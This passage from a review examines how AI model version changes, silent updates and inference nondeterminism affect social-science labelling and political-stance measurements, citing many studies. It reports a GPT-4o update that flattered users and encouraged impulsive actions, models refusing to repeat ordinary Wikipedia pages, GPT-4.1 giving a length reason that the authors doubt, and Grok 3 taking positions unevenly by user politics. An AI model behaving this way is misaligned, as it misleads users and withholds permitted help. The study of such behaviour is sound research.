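Gold labels are tied to the posts, so the researcher can keep them when the model changes. She runs the new version on the hand-coded posts and counts its errors, which takes a few hundred API calls and no new human coding. She needs these new error rates because correcting with the old version's rates can make the estimate worse. In the first example, the newer version labelled 26.1 per cent of the posts "against". Correcting that figure with the older version's sensitivity and specificity gives (0.261 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, or 20.1 per cent, which is further from the true 30 per cent than the uncorrected figure.

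A silent change could lead her to make this mistake without knowing it. Design-based supervised learning gives better protection if she draws the gold sample from the entire collection and compares the gold labels with the labels she stored. Even if an alias such as `chat-latest` pointed to several versions during the study, the sample would contain errors from each version in roughly the right proportions. To estimate a trend, she would need enough gold labels in each period. New posts also need new gold labels, because the language of the debate may have changed along with the model.

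Correcting labels against human coding makes a model's retirement less damaging. If the author publishes the posts, the stored labels, the gold labels and the sampling probabilities, anyone can recompute the corrected estimate after the model is gone. A sceptic can also draw a new random sample, have her own coders label it and correct the stored labels again. This would test the finding itself, even if she did not know whether the company had changed the model or the author had reported the right version.

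Researchers who put political questionnaires to a model cannot use any of these corrections, because they have no gold labels for its opinions.

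## Whether one named model gives the same answer over time

A researcher who relies on a dated snapshot expects it to give the same answers in December as in March. Advocates of open weights doubt this and trust only files they have stored themselves. Two runs on the same posts may differ even when the probabilities behind the answers have not changed. The researcher can deal with this scatter by averaging several runs. The probabilities could also shift without any change in the model's name. Such a shift is worse because it can create a false trend, just as a change of version does, and she can't detect it from the name.

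### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the token with the highest score, so chance should play no part. Answers still vary because the scores can differ slightly from run to run. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (Atil, Aykent and colleagues, 2024) is an early discussion of this variation.

Computing each score takes a very large number of additions and multiplications. The computer stores numbers in floating-point form, which has a limited number of digits, and rounds as it goes, so the order of the additions affects the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4 and rounds this to 100. Adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds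 to 101. Real models do many of their calculations in bfloat16, a compact format that keeps only two to three significant digits.

The order changes mainly because of batching. A server saves time by processing many users' requests together, and the size of each batch depends on how busy the server is. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software splits long sums into blocks, and therefore how it rounds them. So the label for the heating-bill post can depend on how many other people sent requests at the same moment. Thinking Machines Lab argued in September 2025, in a paper quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that varying batch sizes were the primary cause for nearly all hosted models. Programmers had previously attributed the problem to the parallel parts of a chip finishing in an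 unpredictable order.

Thinking Machines Lab also published a remedy, a set of routines that split the sums the same way whatever the batch size. LMSYS built these into SGLang, a program for serving language models. A researcher who runs her own server can use them, but one who uses a hosted model depends on what the provider has installed.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, found that answers could also change significantly with the batch size and with the number and type of graphics processors. Models that reason before they answer were affected most, because a rounding difference in an early token can change all the reasoning that follows. If rounding changed one token in 10,000, a model that returns only a one-token label would almost never be affected, but 2,000 tokens of reasoning would have an 18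 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰) of at least one change, though not every change would alter the final label.

Many large models are also mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. A tiny rounding difference can change which sub-networks a token passes through. According to *The deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026), a post on the engineering blog tianpan.co, such a change for a single token can alter everything that follows.

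When a model returns a label directly, rounding matters only if the two leading tokens are almost tied. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* expresses the remaining randomness as a background temperature, the effective temperature at which a model runs when its nominal setting is zero. If "against" scores 0.1 more than "other" for one post, and the model still returns "other" in 5 runs out of 100, the softmax formula gives exp(0.1 / *T*) = 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so the background temperature *T* is 0.034. At that temperature, the model would practically never change its label for the heating-bill post, where the scores were 1 and 0. Unstable labels therefore occur mostly on borderline posts.

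OpenAI gave its customers two tools for this problem. A seed fixes the random draws, and a system fingerprint, a code returned with each answer, is meant to reveal changes in server configuration. OpenAI promises only that outputs "will mostly be identical" with the same seed, fingerprint and settings, according to documentation quoted by tianpan.co. A new fingerprint is a useful warning, but outputs may differ even when the fingerprint is unchanged. A researcher could also look for near-ties in the token probabilities if the model returns them, which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not.

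In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible through a company's API. They illustrate the problem with the sentiment of corporate filings and trace its effect on regression results.

### The same open-weight models on 33 hosts

The most extensive test of how often this changes a political label is the August 2026 study of request routing by Higton and colleagues. They had language models classify sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, and repeated the classification 100 times for every sentence. They sent the requests through OpenRouter to eight models across 33 hosts. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware, producing about a million labels in total.

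No open-weight model was fully repeatable through the routing service. Depending on the model, between 26 and 92 per cent of sentences received the same label all 100 times. The same task was fully repeatable on the researchers' own hardware at a temperature of zero.

Agreement across all 100 runs is a demanding standard, and the 26 per cent figure does not show how often two runs would disagree. If each of the other 74 per cent of sentences received the same label in 99 runs and a different one in the remaining run, two runs picked at random would disagree on only about 1.5 per cent of all sentences. If each of those sentences were instead evenly split between two labels, two runs would disagree on about 37 per cent. A researcher could ignore the first rate of disagreement in most studies, but the second would make any single run nearly useless.

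Some of the variation came from differences between hosts, which may store the weights at different precisions or run them with different software. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) describes a benchmark that ran one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, through the same mathematics examination 32 times on each of several hosts, with surprisingly different scores.

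Using a single host would not have been enough, however, because Higton and colleagues found that most of the variance arose within hosts for five of the eight models. Varying batch sizes could produce this pattern, as could a host running one model on several types of chip. The labels alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

The result on local hardware is good evidence for storing the weights. It extends what Barrie, Palmer and Spirling saw in their monthly runs of one local copy of Llama, though Barrie worked on both studies. But it shows only that results repeat on a particular installation, because local results still depend on the complete hardware and software, as Coqueret and colleagues point out.

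The study is indirect evidence about closed snapshots. OpenAI also serves its models to many customers at once, so similar scatter is likely, but outsiders cannot run GPT-4o on their own hardware for comparison. This scatter also does not imply a shift over time, because the 100 labels for a sentence could vary around the same probabilities month after month.

### Repeated runs of GPT-4 on genetics articles

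In an early test of a closed model over several weeks, Aronson, Machini and colleagues (2023) examined whether GPT-4 could sort research articles for geneticists (*Preparing to Integrate Generative Pretrained Transformer Series 4 models into Genetic Variant*). NEJM AI later published the study, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where most of the authors worked. The better-known study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared two versions of GPT-4, so it doesn't show how stable one version is.

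The task closely resembled a labelling study in social science. A geneticist or genetic counsellor had read 72 articles, each paired with one genetic variant. The first prompt asked whether the article contained functional evidence (evidence about how the variant affects a protein). If it did, a second prompt asked whether the evidence pointed to a harmful variant, a benign one, or not clearly to either.

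Between December 2023 and February 2024, the researchers ran the full set 22 times on one preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, with the temperature at zero. They did the last 20 runs on four days from 22 January to 8 February, five runs a day. All 20 used the same seed and returned the same fingerprint, but the results still varied.

In those runs the model found 92.2 per cent of the articles with functional evidence, with a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points, or about one article, since 47 of the 72 contained such evidence. The second prompt gave less stable results. When the model classified evidence as benign, it was right 76.6 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 8.6 points. Each run placed only about ten articles in that category, so one or two changed labels changed the figure substantially. A political scientist who reports precision for a rare category from a single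 run faces the same problem.

Aronson and colleagues also reported drift, because the results seemed to move before 22 January and settle afterwards. The evidence is much weaker, since only two GPT-4 Turbo runs took place before that date, and the researchers updated their software and began fixing the seed around the time of the second. They acknowledge that ordinary scatter might explain the apparent drift.

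A researcher needs several runs on each date to distinguish a shift over time from ordinary variation between runs. Suppose the share of articles found has a standard deviation of 2.0 points between runs, as in the final 20, and differs by 5 points between December and March. With one run on each date, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time. With five runs on each date, a gap that large between the averages would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 comparisons.

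### Refusals by GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 in 2025

Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, describe AI Watchman, a system for detecting shifts over longer periods. It sends a model the words "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a Wikipedia page, and records whether the model repeats the text or refuses. It uses 3,121 pages on 421 topics. Most of the topics come from the research agenda of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 are subjects that Chinese websites heavily censor. The researchers fixed the version of each page so that later edits to Wikipedia could not affect the results.

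In the summer of 2025, the program queried GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek every two weeks. It counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I can't repeat" or a safety error code. The requests involved encyclopedia articles, and refusals were rare. By September, GPT-4.1 was refusing 3.9 per cent of requests and GPT-5 1.2 per cent.

Refusal rates on a few topics changed abruptly. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent, while GPT-5's did not rise. On abortion, GPT-5's rate rose from zero to 20 per cent in the round dated 2 September, as it began to refuse two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". Its answers mentioned dangerous procedural details and medical dosages. About a week later, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on abortion reached 30 per cent.

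The program normally sends each page only once per round, so these jumps could have been scatter. Dai and colleagues therefore sent four pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each:

| Wikipedia page | Result in the regular rounds | Explicit refusals in 100 extra runs |
|---|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | Regularly refused | 100 |
| "Abortion" | Newly refused | 88 |
| "Anti-abortion movements" | Not refused | 75 |
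| "Skilled worker" (for comparison) | Not refused | 0 |

In the other 12 runs on "Abortion", the model failed to repeat the text without openly refusing. The third row suggests that single queries can miss refusals, since the regular rounds had recorded none for a page that GPT-4.1 now refused three times out of four. But the second row is evidence of a real shift. If GPT-4.1 had always refused "Abortion" 88 per cent of the time, it would have passed one regular round without an explicit refusal about one time in eight, and three rounds in a row only about one time in 600. Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably did increase. A set of 100 runs from before the change would have made this conclusion much more certain.

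The evidence on Israel is thinner because it rests on the regular rounds. Each topic had at most ten pages, so the increase probably means that GPT-4.1 refused six pages instead of two. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.17. With 421 topics, a few jumps of this size would be unsurprising even if nothing had changed. Over the whole period, GPT-4.1 sometimes repeated and sometimes refused 173 of the pages.

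The data also do not show why refusals increased. Dai and colleagues note that the war in Gaza was in the news in August, and that the Texas legislature passed a bill against abortion medication on 3 September. They acknowledge that they can only speculate about a link, and that random variation or some other system update could be responsible. The timing is also imprecise, because a round of queries took about ten days and the program dated the answers by the day the batch finished. Some of the answers dated 2 September could therefore come from late August.

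OpenAI's changelog lists no change to GPT-4.1 or GPT-5 in those weeks. It also lists no newer GPT-4.1 snapshot that the company could have switched the name to. If the refusals did shift, the shift is a plausible case of silent change.

The refusals may not reflect the politics of the topic. GPT-4.1 cited the length of the text in 69.8 per cent of its refusals, compared with 5.2 per cent for GPT-5. Dai and colleagues doubt that length was the real reason, because GPT-4.1 repeated more than 380 pages that were longer than one it had refused as too long. Still, a model that declines to copy out a long article about Israel has not expressed a position on Israel, and a researcher should not read these rates as a measure of its stance.

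Running each page more times would help separate a shift from scatter, but it is expensive. One round cost about $55 for GPT-4.1 and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5. Running every page 100 times would cost about $5,500 and at least $15,000 per round, respectively. Repeating only a small, fixed set of pages in every round would cost less. Sending the same pages to an open-weight model on local hardware would also help detect faults in the monitoring program.

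### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI itself confirmed one such change in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes an update that made GPT-4o in ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Late on 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the effects, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

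A researcher who gave ChatGPT the same political questionnaire every day that week would have tested the old version, the new version, the new version with different hidden instructions, and then the old version again, all under the name GPT-4o. A model trained to please its users might also agree more readily with any statement in the questionnaire, which would look like a change in political stance.

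OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update proactively, because it expected the change to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had posted about the update on 25 April. The company said it had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in ChatGPT since May 2024, and promised to announce even subtle ones in future.

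For most published research, the important question is whether the update reached the API. The answer depends on the name the researcher used:

| Way of reaching GPT-4o | What it gave in late April 2025 | Affected by the update? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | The newest version, then the restored one | Yes |
| `chatgpt-4o-latest` in the API | The model used in ChatGPT | Possibly |
| `gpt-4o` in the API | The snapshot of August 2024 | No evidence that it was |
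| Dated snapshots in the API | The named snapshot | No evidence that they were |

OpenAI's account describes an update to "GPT-4o in ChatGPT" and mentions no change to a dated snapshot. Its changelog lists no new dated text version of GPT-4o that month. In two threads on OpenAI's forum, *Why Does OpenAI's API Struggle to Match ChatGPT's Commercial Response Quality* and *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, users were told that plain `gpt-4o` pointed to the August 2024 snapshot. A labelling study that used either `gpt-4o` or the dated snapshot was therefore probably unaffected. Supporters of fixed versions expect this kind of protection from a snapshot, but the evidence for it here comes from OpenAI's own records rather than repeated measurements.

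Reports conflict on whether the update reached `chatgpt-4o-latest`. Neowin's *OpenAI releases improved GPT-4o model with better intelligence and personality* (2025) stated that developers could not yet use the update through the API. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) stated that this alias continued to point to the most recent ChatGPT model. The changelog cannot settle the question, because it did not reliably list changes to the alias; Willison noticed that it did not mention an update in March. He called the alias risky to build on because it tended to change without warning. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o*, the model's page in the API documentation, lists no dated snapshot for it, so researchers who used the alias could not fix the version even if they knew it might change.

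Later updates have reached the API. In March 2026, OpenAI corrected a small fault in how GPT-5.4 processed images and told customers that no action was required. On 28 May 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant in both ChatGPT and the API but kept the name.

### When the researcher cannot name the model

All these checks assume that the researcher knows which model she is using. Sampaio (2025), in *The invisible orchestrator*, describes two situations in which she does not. The first arose with the launch of GPT-5, when ChatGPT began to choose a model for each request, sending simple requests to a smaller, faster model and complex ones to a slower model. It also decides whether to search the web. Sampaio, a political scientist at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil, suggests that the choice may depend on things the user cannot see, such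 as cost or how busy the system is.

Automatic model selection could distort a comparison even if every underlying model stayed the same. Suppose 30 per cent of each party's posts are hostile to the carbon tax, and party B's legislators write longer and more complicated posts. The system sends 80 per cent of party A's posts to the small model but only 40 per cent of party B's. Both models find 85 per cent of the hostile posts. The small model wrongly marks 15 per cent of the non-hostile posts as hostile, and the large one 3 per cent. The measured share of hostile posts would be 34.3 per cent for party A and 31.0 per cent for party B, a gap of about three points that comes entirely from the routing. Running the system again would not reveal the error, because the same posts would tend to go to the same models.

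A researcher can avoid this by using the API, where OpenAI offered `gpt-5`, `gpt-5-mini` and `gpt-5-nano` as separate models from the start. Sampaio overgeneralizes when he treats a name such as GPT-4o as a constantly changing service. That describes ChatGPT and the moving aliases, but the evidence from April 2025 suggests dated snapshots in the API were more stable.

NVivo, Atlas.ti and MAXQDA, the three most widely used programs for qualitative analysis, now summarise and classify texts with a built-in GPT model. When Sampaio wrote in October 2025, users did not know which one. Two researchers using the same version of MAXQDA could get different codes for the same interviews if the model changed between their sessions. Reporting the program's version therefore does not identify the model that produced the codes. A researcher cannot complete the GUIDE-LLM item on the exact model unless the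 software company discloses it.

Sampaio advises authors to report in the body of the article any detail the software does not disclose, and to check important findings with a more stable, open model.

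## How political answers changed from GPT-3.5 to later versions

Once a company retires a snapshot, researchers have to run their questionnaires on a newer version, whose political answers may differ. Most comparisons of OpenAI's models since 2023 have found newer versions closer to the political centre than GPT-3.5, though still on the left, but one found GPT-5.2 further left than GPT-3.5. The size of the change, and sometimes its direction, depends on how the researchers asked the questions and handled refusals.

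### GPT-4's refusals in June 2023

The best-known early comparison is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023). They tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, one of which used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls. They instructed the model to pick the best single option and set the temperature to 0.1, so chance played little part.

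GPT-4 answered 97.6 per cent of the questions (about 1,470) in March and 22.1 per cent (about 333) in June. The March version answered a question about the future standing of the United States by predicting that the country would become less important in the world, while the June version gave the reply that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions.

GPT-3.5 kept answering almost every question, but 27 per cent of its answers changed between the March and June versions. Two runs of the March version differed on only 2.8 per cent of the questions, and two runs of the June version on 7.0 per cent, so random sampling explains at most a small part of the change. The study by Chen and colleagues is therefore good evidence of version drift in opinions, but it does not show the drift's political direction because it did not score the changed answers as left or right.

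They also reported that GPT-4 had become much worse at several tasks, but their results suggest that its behaviour changed more than its ability. The share of its programming answers that ran without editing fell from 52 per cent in March to 10 per cent in June, mainly because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. When they removed these marks, the June version solved 70 per cent of the problems, while the March version still solved 52 per cent. Similarly, a model that declines an opinion question may choose an option if the researcher words the prompt differently, so a fall in usable answers does not prove that the model has become neutral.

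### How refusals change an average stance

Suppose a questionnaire has 100 items, and each answer scores −1 if it is left-wing and +1 if it is right-wing. The older version of a model answers all of them, averaging −0.10 on the 20 mild items and −0.70 on the 80 contentious ones. The newer version gives the same answers to the mild items and refuses the contentious ones.

| Treatment of refusals | Older version | Newer version | Apparent shift to the right |
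|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | −0.58 | −0.10 | 0.48 |
| Count them as neutral (0) | −0.58 | −0.02 | 0.56 |
| Compare only the items both versions answered | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0 |

The first two methods show a large move to the centre even though no opinion has reversed. Comparing only the shared items avoids this, but it leaves 20 mild items, from which the researcher can learn little about the other 80. She needs to report the refusal rate next to the average and explain how she treated the refusals.

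How researchers handle refusals also affects measurements of current models. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of American policy proposals. They placed the models on a scale built from the simulated preferences of politicians, on which Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Mitt Romney +9.5. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0. Claude sometimes refused to choose, and the researchers counted each refusal as an even split between the two policies, which may explain part of its more moderate score. They left out Gemini 3.1 Pro because it refused too often.

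Excluding models that often refuse to answer changes the sample. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) excluded four of 72 models because they refused more than a quarter of the items on Smartvote, a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire. In the same study, refusals also depended on the prompt. Gemini refused 98 per cent of brief German questions about Swiss popular votes, but only 13 per cent of those that came with full context. A researcher who adds context to the prompt when changing versions could mistake its effect for a change in the model.

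Refusals can also favour one side. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), Claude 3 Haiku refused to estimate how favourably voters saw Kamala Harris but gave estimates for Donald Trump. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took a position in at most 8 per cent of its answers to a first question and a first follow-up. After a second follow-up, it took a position for 56 per cent of strongly liberal users and 68 per cent of moderately liberal ones, but did so less often for other users. An average of the positions it took would therefore mostly reflect its answers to liberals. The conversations date from February 2026, and researchers can no longer question Grok 3 to find out why it treated users differently.

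### Political Compass scores up to GPT-5.2

Many studies of models' stances use the Political Compass, an online questionnaire with 62 statements. The respondent must choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree" for each statement, with no neutral option. The answers give an economic score, from left (−10) to right (10), and a social score, from libertarian (−10) to authoritarian (10).

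Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, ran the test 100 times each on `gpt-3.5-turbo-0301` and `gpt-4-0314`:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic score (standard deviation) | −6.59 (0.78) | −5.40 (0.43) | +1.19 |
| Social score (standard deviation) | −6.07 (0.73) | −4.73 (0.34) | +1.34 |

A randomly chosen GPT-4 run had a 91 per cent chance of scoring further right on economics than a randomly chosen GPT-3.5 run, and a 95 per cent chance of scoring less libertarian. The difference is very reliable but small. Weber and colleagues call it negligible because both models stayed well inside the libertarian-left quarter of the chart. The two snapshots date from the same month, so this is a difference between two models rather than a trend over time.

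Some of the difference may come from how strongly the models expressed themselves. GPT-3.5 chose one of the two "strongly" options 31 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 only 3 per cent. These figures include runs in which the researchers had assigned the model a political role. Yet both models agreed with 37 per cent of the statements.

Milder answers alone can move a score towards the centre. A common formula for the economic score adds up a weight for each answer, divides the sum by 8 and adds 0.38. Suppose that on four items "strongly agree" has a weight of −7 and "agree" has −5. A model that moves from "strongly agree" to "agree" on all four raises the sum by 8 and shifts its score one point to the right, although it still agrees with every statement. The equal totals for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 do not prove that this happened, because some items could have switched in each direction and cancelled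 out.

In 2025, Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu compared versions over time more closely. Their snapshots included `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613`, `gpt-3.5-turbo-1106` and a GPT-4 version from November 2023, according to ZME Science's *ChatGPT seems to be shifting to the right*. They collected 3,000 responses from each model, using three accounts and the default temperature (Hedrih, 2025, *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically*). The newer versions scored further right but remained in the libertarian-left quadrant, according to Desmarais (2025) in *ChatGPT may be shifting ‘rightward’ in political bias, study finds*. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT’s Political Views Are Shifting Right, a New Analysis Finds* reports that the shift was significant on both the economic and the social axis, and larger for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.

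With so many responses, even a very small difference can be statistically significant. If each response were a complete test, and the scores varied as much as GPT-3.5's economic scores did in Weber and colleagues' study, a difference of 0.04 points on the 20-point scale would be significant. The comparison is therefore more useful for showing the direction of the change than its size. It also shows that a stance can change within one model family in five months.

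In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) extended the earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They used a fixed, dated version of each model and varied the prompts. Across 4,000 generated answers, they found clear shifts between versions. The newer models appeared less left-leaning but still gave answers typical of progressive people on a personality test. Four of the five researchers had also worked on the 2024 study, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

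Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, found the opposite for GPT-5.2. They put the same 62 statements to three OpenAI models in English and Spanish, and later in French. The French scores below are the English scores plus the reported shifts.

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic score, English | −2.77 | −1.86 | −3.65 |
| Economic score, Spanish | −1.72 | −2.15 | −3.34 |
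| Economic score, French | −0.52 | −2.53 | −3.75 |
| Social score, English | −4.15 | −4.57 | −5.20 |
| Social score, Spanish | −4.24 | −4.90 | −5.77 |
| Social score, French | −1.64 | −5.48 | −5.93 |

GPT-5.2 is the most left-wing and the most libertarian of the three models in every language. On economics, the order of the other two depends on the language. GPT-4o is 0.9 points to the right of GPT-3.5 in English but 2.0 points to the left in French. Two studies of the same version change could therefore report opposite economic trends if one tested in English and the other in French. Levy Yeyati and colleagues note that the translations may not be exact equivalents, so differences between the questionnaires could explain part of the language effect.

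Each score from Weber and colleagues is an average over six personas, so it is not directly comparable with the scores from Aksoy and colleagues. One persona was neutral. For the other five, the researchers told the model to answer as a supporter of an Argentine political tradition, such as Peronism or the libertarian movement of President Javier Milei. The average therefore depends heavily on how a model responds to these instructions, which can change between versions. When told to answer as a right-wing libertarian, GPT-3.5 scored 1.88 on the social axis, which is on the authoritarian side, and GPT-4 scored −3.02.

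If a new version's neutral answers move 1.2 points to the right while its answers in the other five personas move an average of 1.3 points to the left, the overall score moves left by (5 × 1.3 − 1.2) / 6, or about 0.9 points. GPT-5.2 could therefore be less left-wing than GPT-3.5 when it answers as itself but more left-wing on average when it plays Argentine partisans, and both studies would be right. Separate scores for the neutral persona would show whether this is the case.

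### Weekly answers from three providers

*Changing Tunes*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks. Every week the researchers asked 200 questions on 12 political topics, derived from real changes in regulation. This weekly schedule captured changes that comparisons of a few snapshots miss. The answers were generally neutral but drifted slightly to the right, more so on some topics. The shifts often coincided with new version releases. The models also hedged more and expressed less certainty over time.

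The hedging complicates the result. If a model's answers lean slightly left at the start, extra qualifications bring them closer to the centre, which would be measured as a move to the right. The facts behind a regulation can also change within 36 weeks, and a model with web access might give a different answer about tariffs because the tariffs have changed.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election*, designed their survey to separate the effects of campaign events from changes in the models. They put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost daily from July to November 2024. Campaign events could alter the answers to some questions. Others should have had the same answer throughout, so any change in those answers probably came from the model or the system around it. The researchers found both gradual drift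 and sudden shifts, usually mild but lasting. Some shifts matched announced updates, and others had no known explanation.

Changing the model still seems to affect answers more than letting a few weeks pass. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), chatbots rated the actions of American presidents. For Gemini and three set-ups of Claude, ratings given 25 days apart differed by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, while their ratings differed from other models' same-day ratings by 0.67 to 0.88 points.

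### Political consistency from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

Phan and colleagues measured whether models treat the two political sides alike, which is different from whether they lean left or right. They paired 50 left-coded subjects with right-coded counterparts, such as gun control with Second Amendment rights. They asked a model, in five wordings, to describe or argue how good, bad, right or wrong each subject was. GPT-5.5 then judged the answers on two measures. Sentiment consistency is high when a model writes about both subjects in a similar tone, with similar caveats. Helpfulness consistency is the average helpfulness of the separate answers, so a model that refuses both requests scores low even though it treats the two sides alike.

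| Version | Sentiment consistency (%) | Helpfulness consistency (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28 | 54 | 41 |
| GPT-4o | 28 | 52 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 67 | 47 |
| o3 | 35 | 87 | 61 |
| GPT-5 | 43 | 87 | 65 |
| GPT-5.1 | 32 | 72 | 52 |
| GPT-5.2 | 35 | 51 | 43 |
| GPT-5.5 | 38 | 76 | 57 |

The average score rose up to GPT-5, fell by about 22 points by GPT-5.2, and then partly recovered. A study comparing only GPT-4 with GPT-5.2 would have found almost no progress, even though GPT-5 had scored much higher than GPT-4. About five-sixths of the fall came from helpfulness, as GPT-5.2 was much less willing than GPT-5 to argue a one-sided case. Its tone also became less even, but by a smaller amount.

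The scores also depend on which model is the judge. When Phan and colleagues had other models judge GPT-5.5, its sentiment consistency ranged from 26.8 to 41.7 per cent. Of six leading models, GPT-5.5 had the highest average when it was the judge and the fourth highest when Gemini 3.1 Pro was. One model judged all the successive GPT versions, so their scores are comparable, but differences of a few points deserve little weight.

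OpenAI's own test ranks some of the versions differently from Phan and colleagues' test. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored about 30 per cent lower on bias than earlier models, using about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Phan and colleagues also found GPT-5 the most consistent of these versions. But o3 had a higher worst-case bias score than GPT-4o in OpenAI's test (0.138 against 0.107, on a scale from 0 to 1), although Phan and colleagues found it far more consistent. Both results can be right because OpenAI counts it as bias when a model presents political opinions as its own, whereas Phan and colleagues asked for one-sided answers and scored models higher for supplying them.

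### What a questionnaire score means for a model

GPT-3.5's score varies a good deal between studies. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024) lists one study that placed it at about −4 on both axes and another at about −3 on the economic axis and −5 on the social axis. Weber and colleagues found −6.6 and −6.1. The economic scores differ by up to 3.6 points, three times the difference that Weber and colleagues measured between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The studies may have used different snapshots, but their prompts also differed; one asked the model for its own choice together with those of an average Democrat and an average Republican. A difference between GPT-3.5's score in one paper and GPT-5.2's in another is therefore not reliable evidence of drift.

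This variation does not come from chance. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) gave 26 models three political questionnaires and found that the scores were highly stable across repeated runs. A score can be stable in this way and still change considerably if the researcher changes the questionnaire's wording or format.

Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *Only a Little to the Left*, object to the Political Compass because its publishers have documented little about how they developed and tested it, some of its statements are leading, and one is about whether astrology works. Faulborn and colleagues compared it with political items from the World Values Survey, which social scientists have used for decades. They put 89 statements from the two sources to 11 models in 30 wordings and classified the replies, most of them free text, as agreeing, disagreeing or neutral.

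GPT-3.5 appeared more left-wing on the Political Compass than on the World Values Survey. The framing of a question can even reverse the answer. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed both that people who are able to work but refuse to should not expect society's support, and that the government should take more responsibility for ensuring everyone is provided for.

However, GPT-3.5 leaned left and GPT-4 was close to the centre on both sets of questions, so the difference between them is not just a product of the Political Compass. The GPT-4 version was `gpt-4-0613`, the June release that had declined most of Chen and colleagues' opinion questions. Faulborn and colleagues' score subtracts the share of answers that disagree with a side from the share that agree, and it includes neutral answers in the total. A model that often avoids taking sides therefore scores near zero. The result is evidence of a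 move away from left-wing answers between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but it does not show that GPT-4 gave more right-wing ones.

A model's score on a forced-choice political test can also change between versions just because the new version has a weaker preference for the first option. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), some models' survey answers become statistically random after a correction for their preference for options in certain positions. Researchers can guard against this position bias by shuffling the options in every run.

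Adding a neutral option is of limited help, because a model's "neither agree nor disagree" is at least as hard to interpret as a person's. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) points out that people choose a middle category for several reasons, including indecision and reluctance to reveal a view.

Models may also be more neutral when they write text than when they must choose between policies. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six models write about political proposals from the Swedish election campaign. With neutrally worded prompts, GPT produced mostly balanced text on 77 of 107 proposals. When Phan and colleagues made GPT-5.5 choose between policies, its answers placed it close to Joe Biden. Free text is the better measure for studying what chatbot users read, because few users ask for a forced choice. A forced choice may still reveal a leaning that the model's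 usual style hides.

### What might have caused the shifts

**Training data** could change a model's stance if a newer version learned from different texts. OpenAI does not disclose its datasets, so outsiders have no direct evidence about this. Liu and colleagues, who could not inspect the data either, wrote that the shifts they observed were "not directly linked to changes in training datasets" (quoted by Hedrih). Press accounts of their study still list training data as a possible cause.

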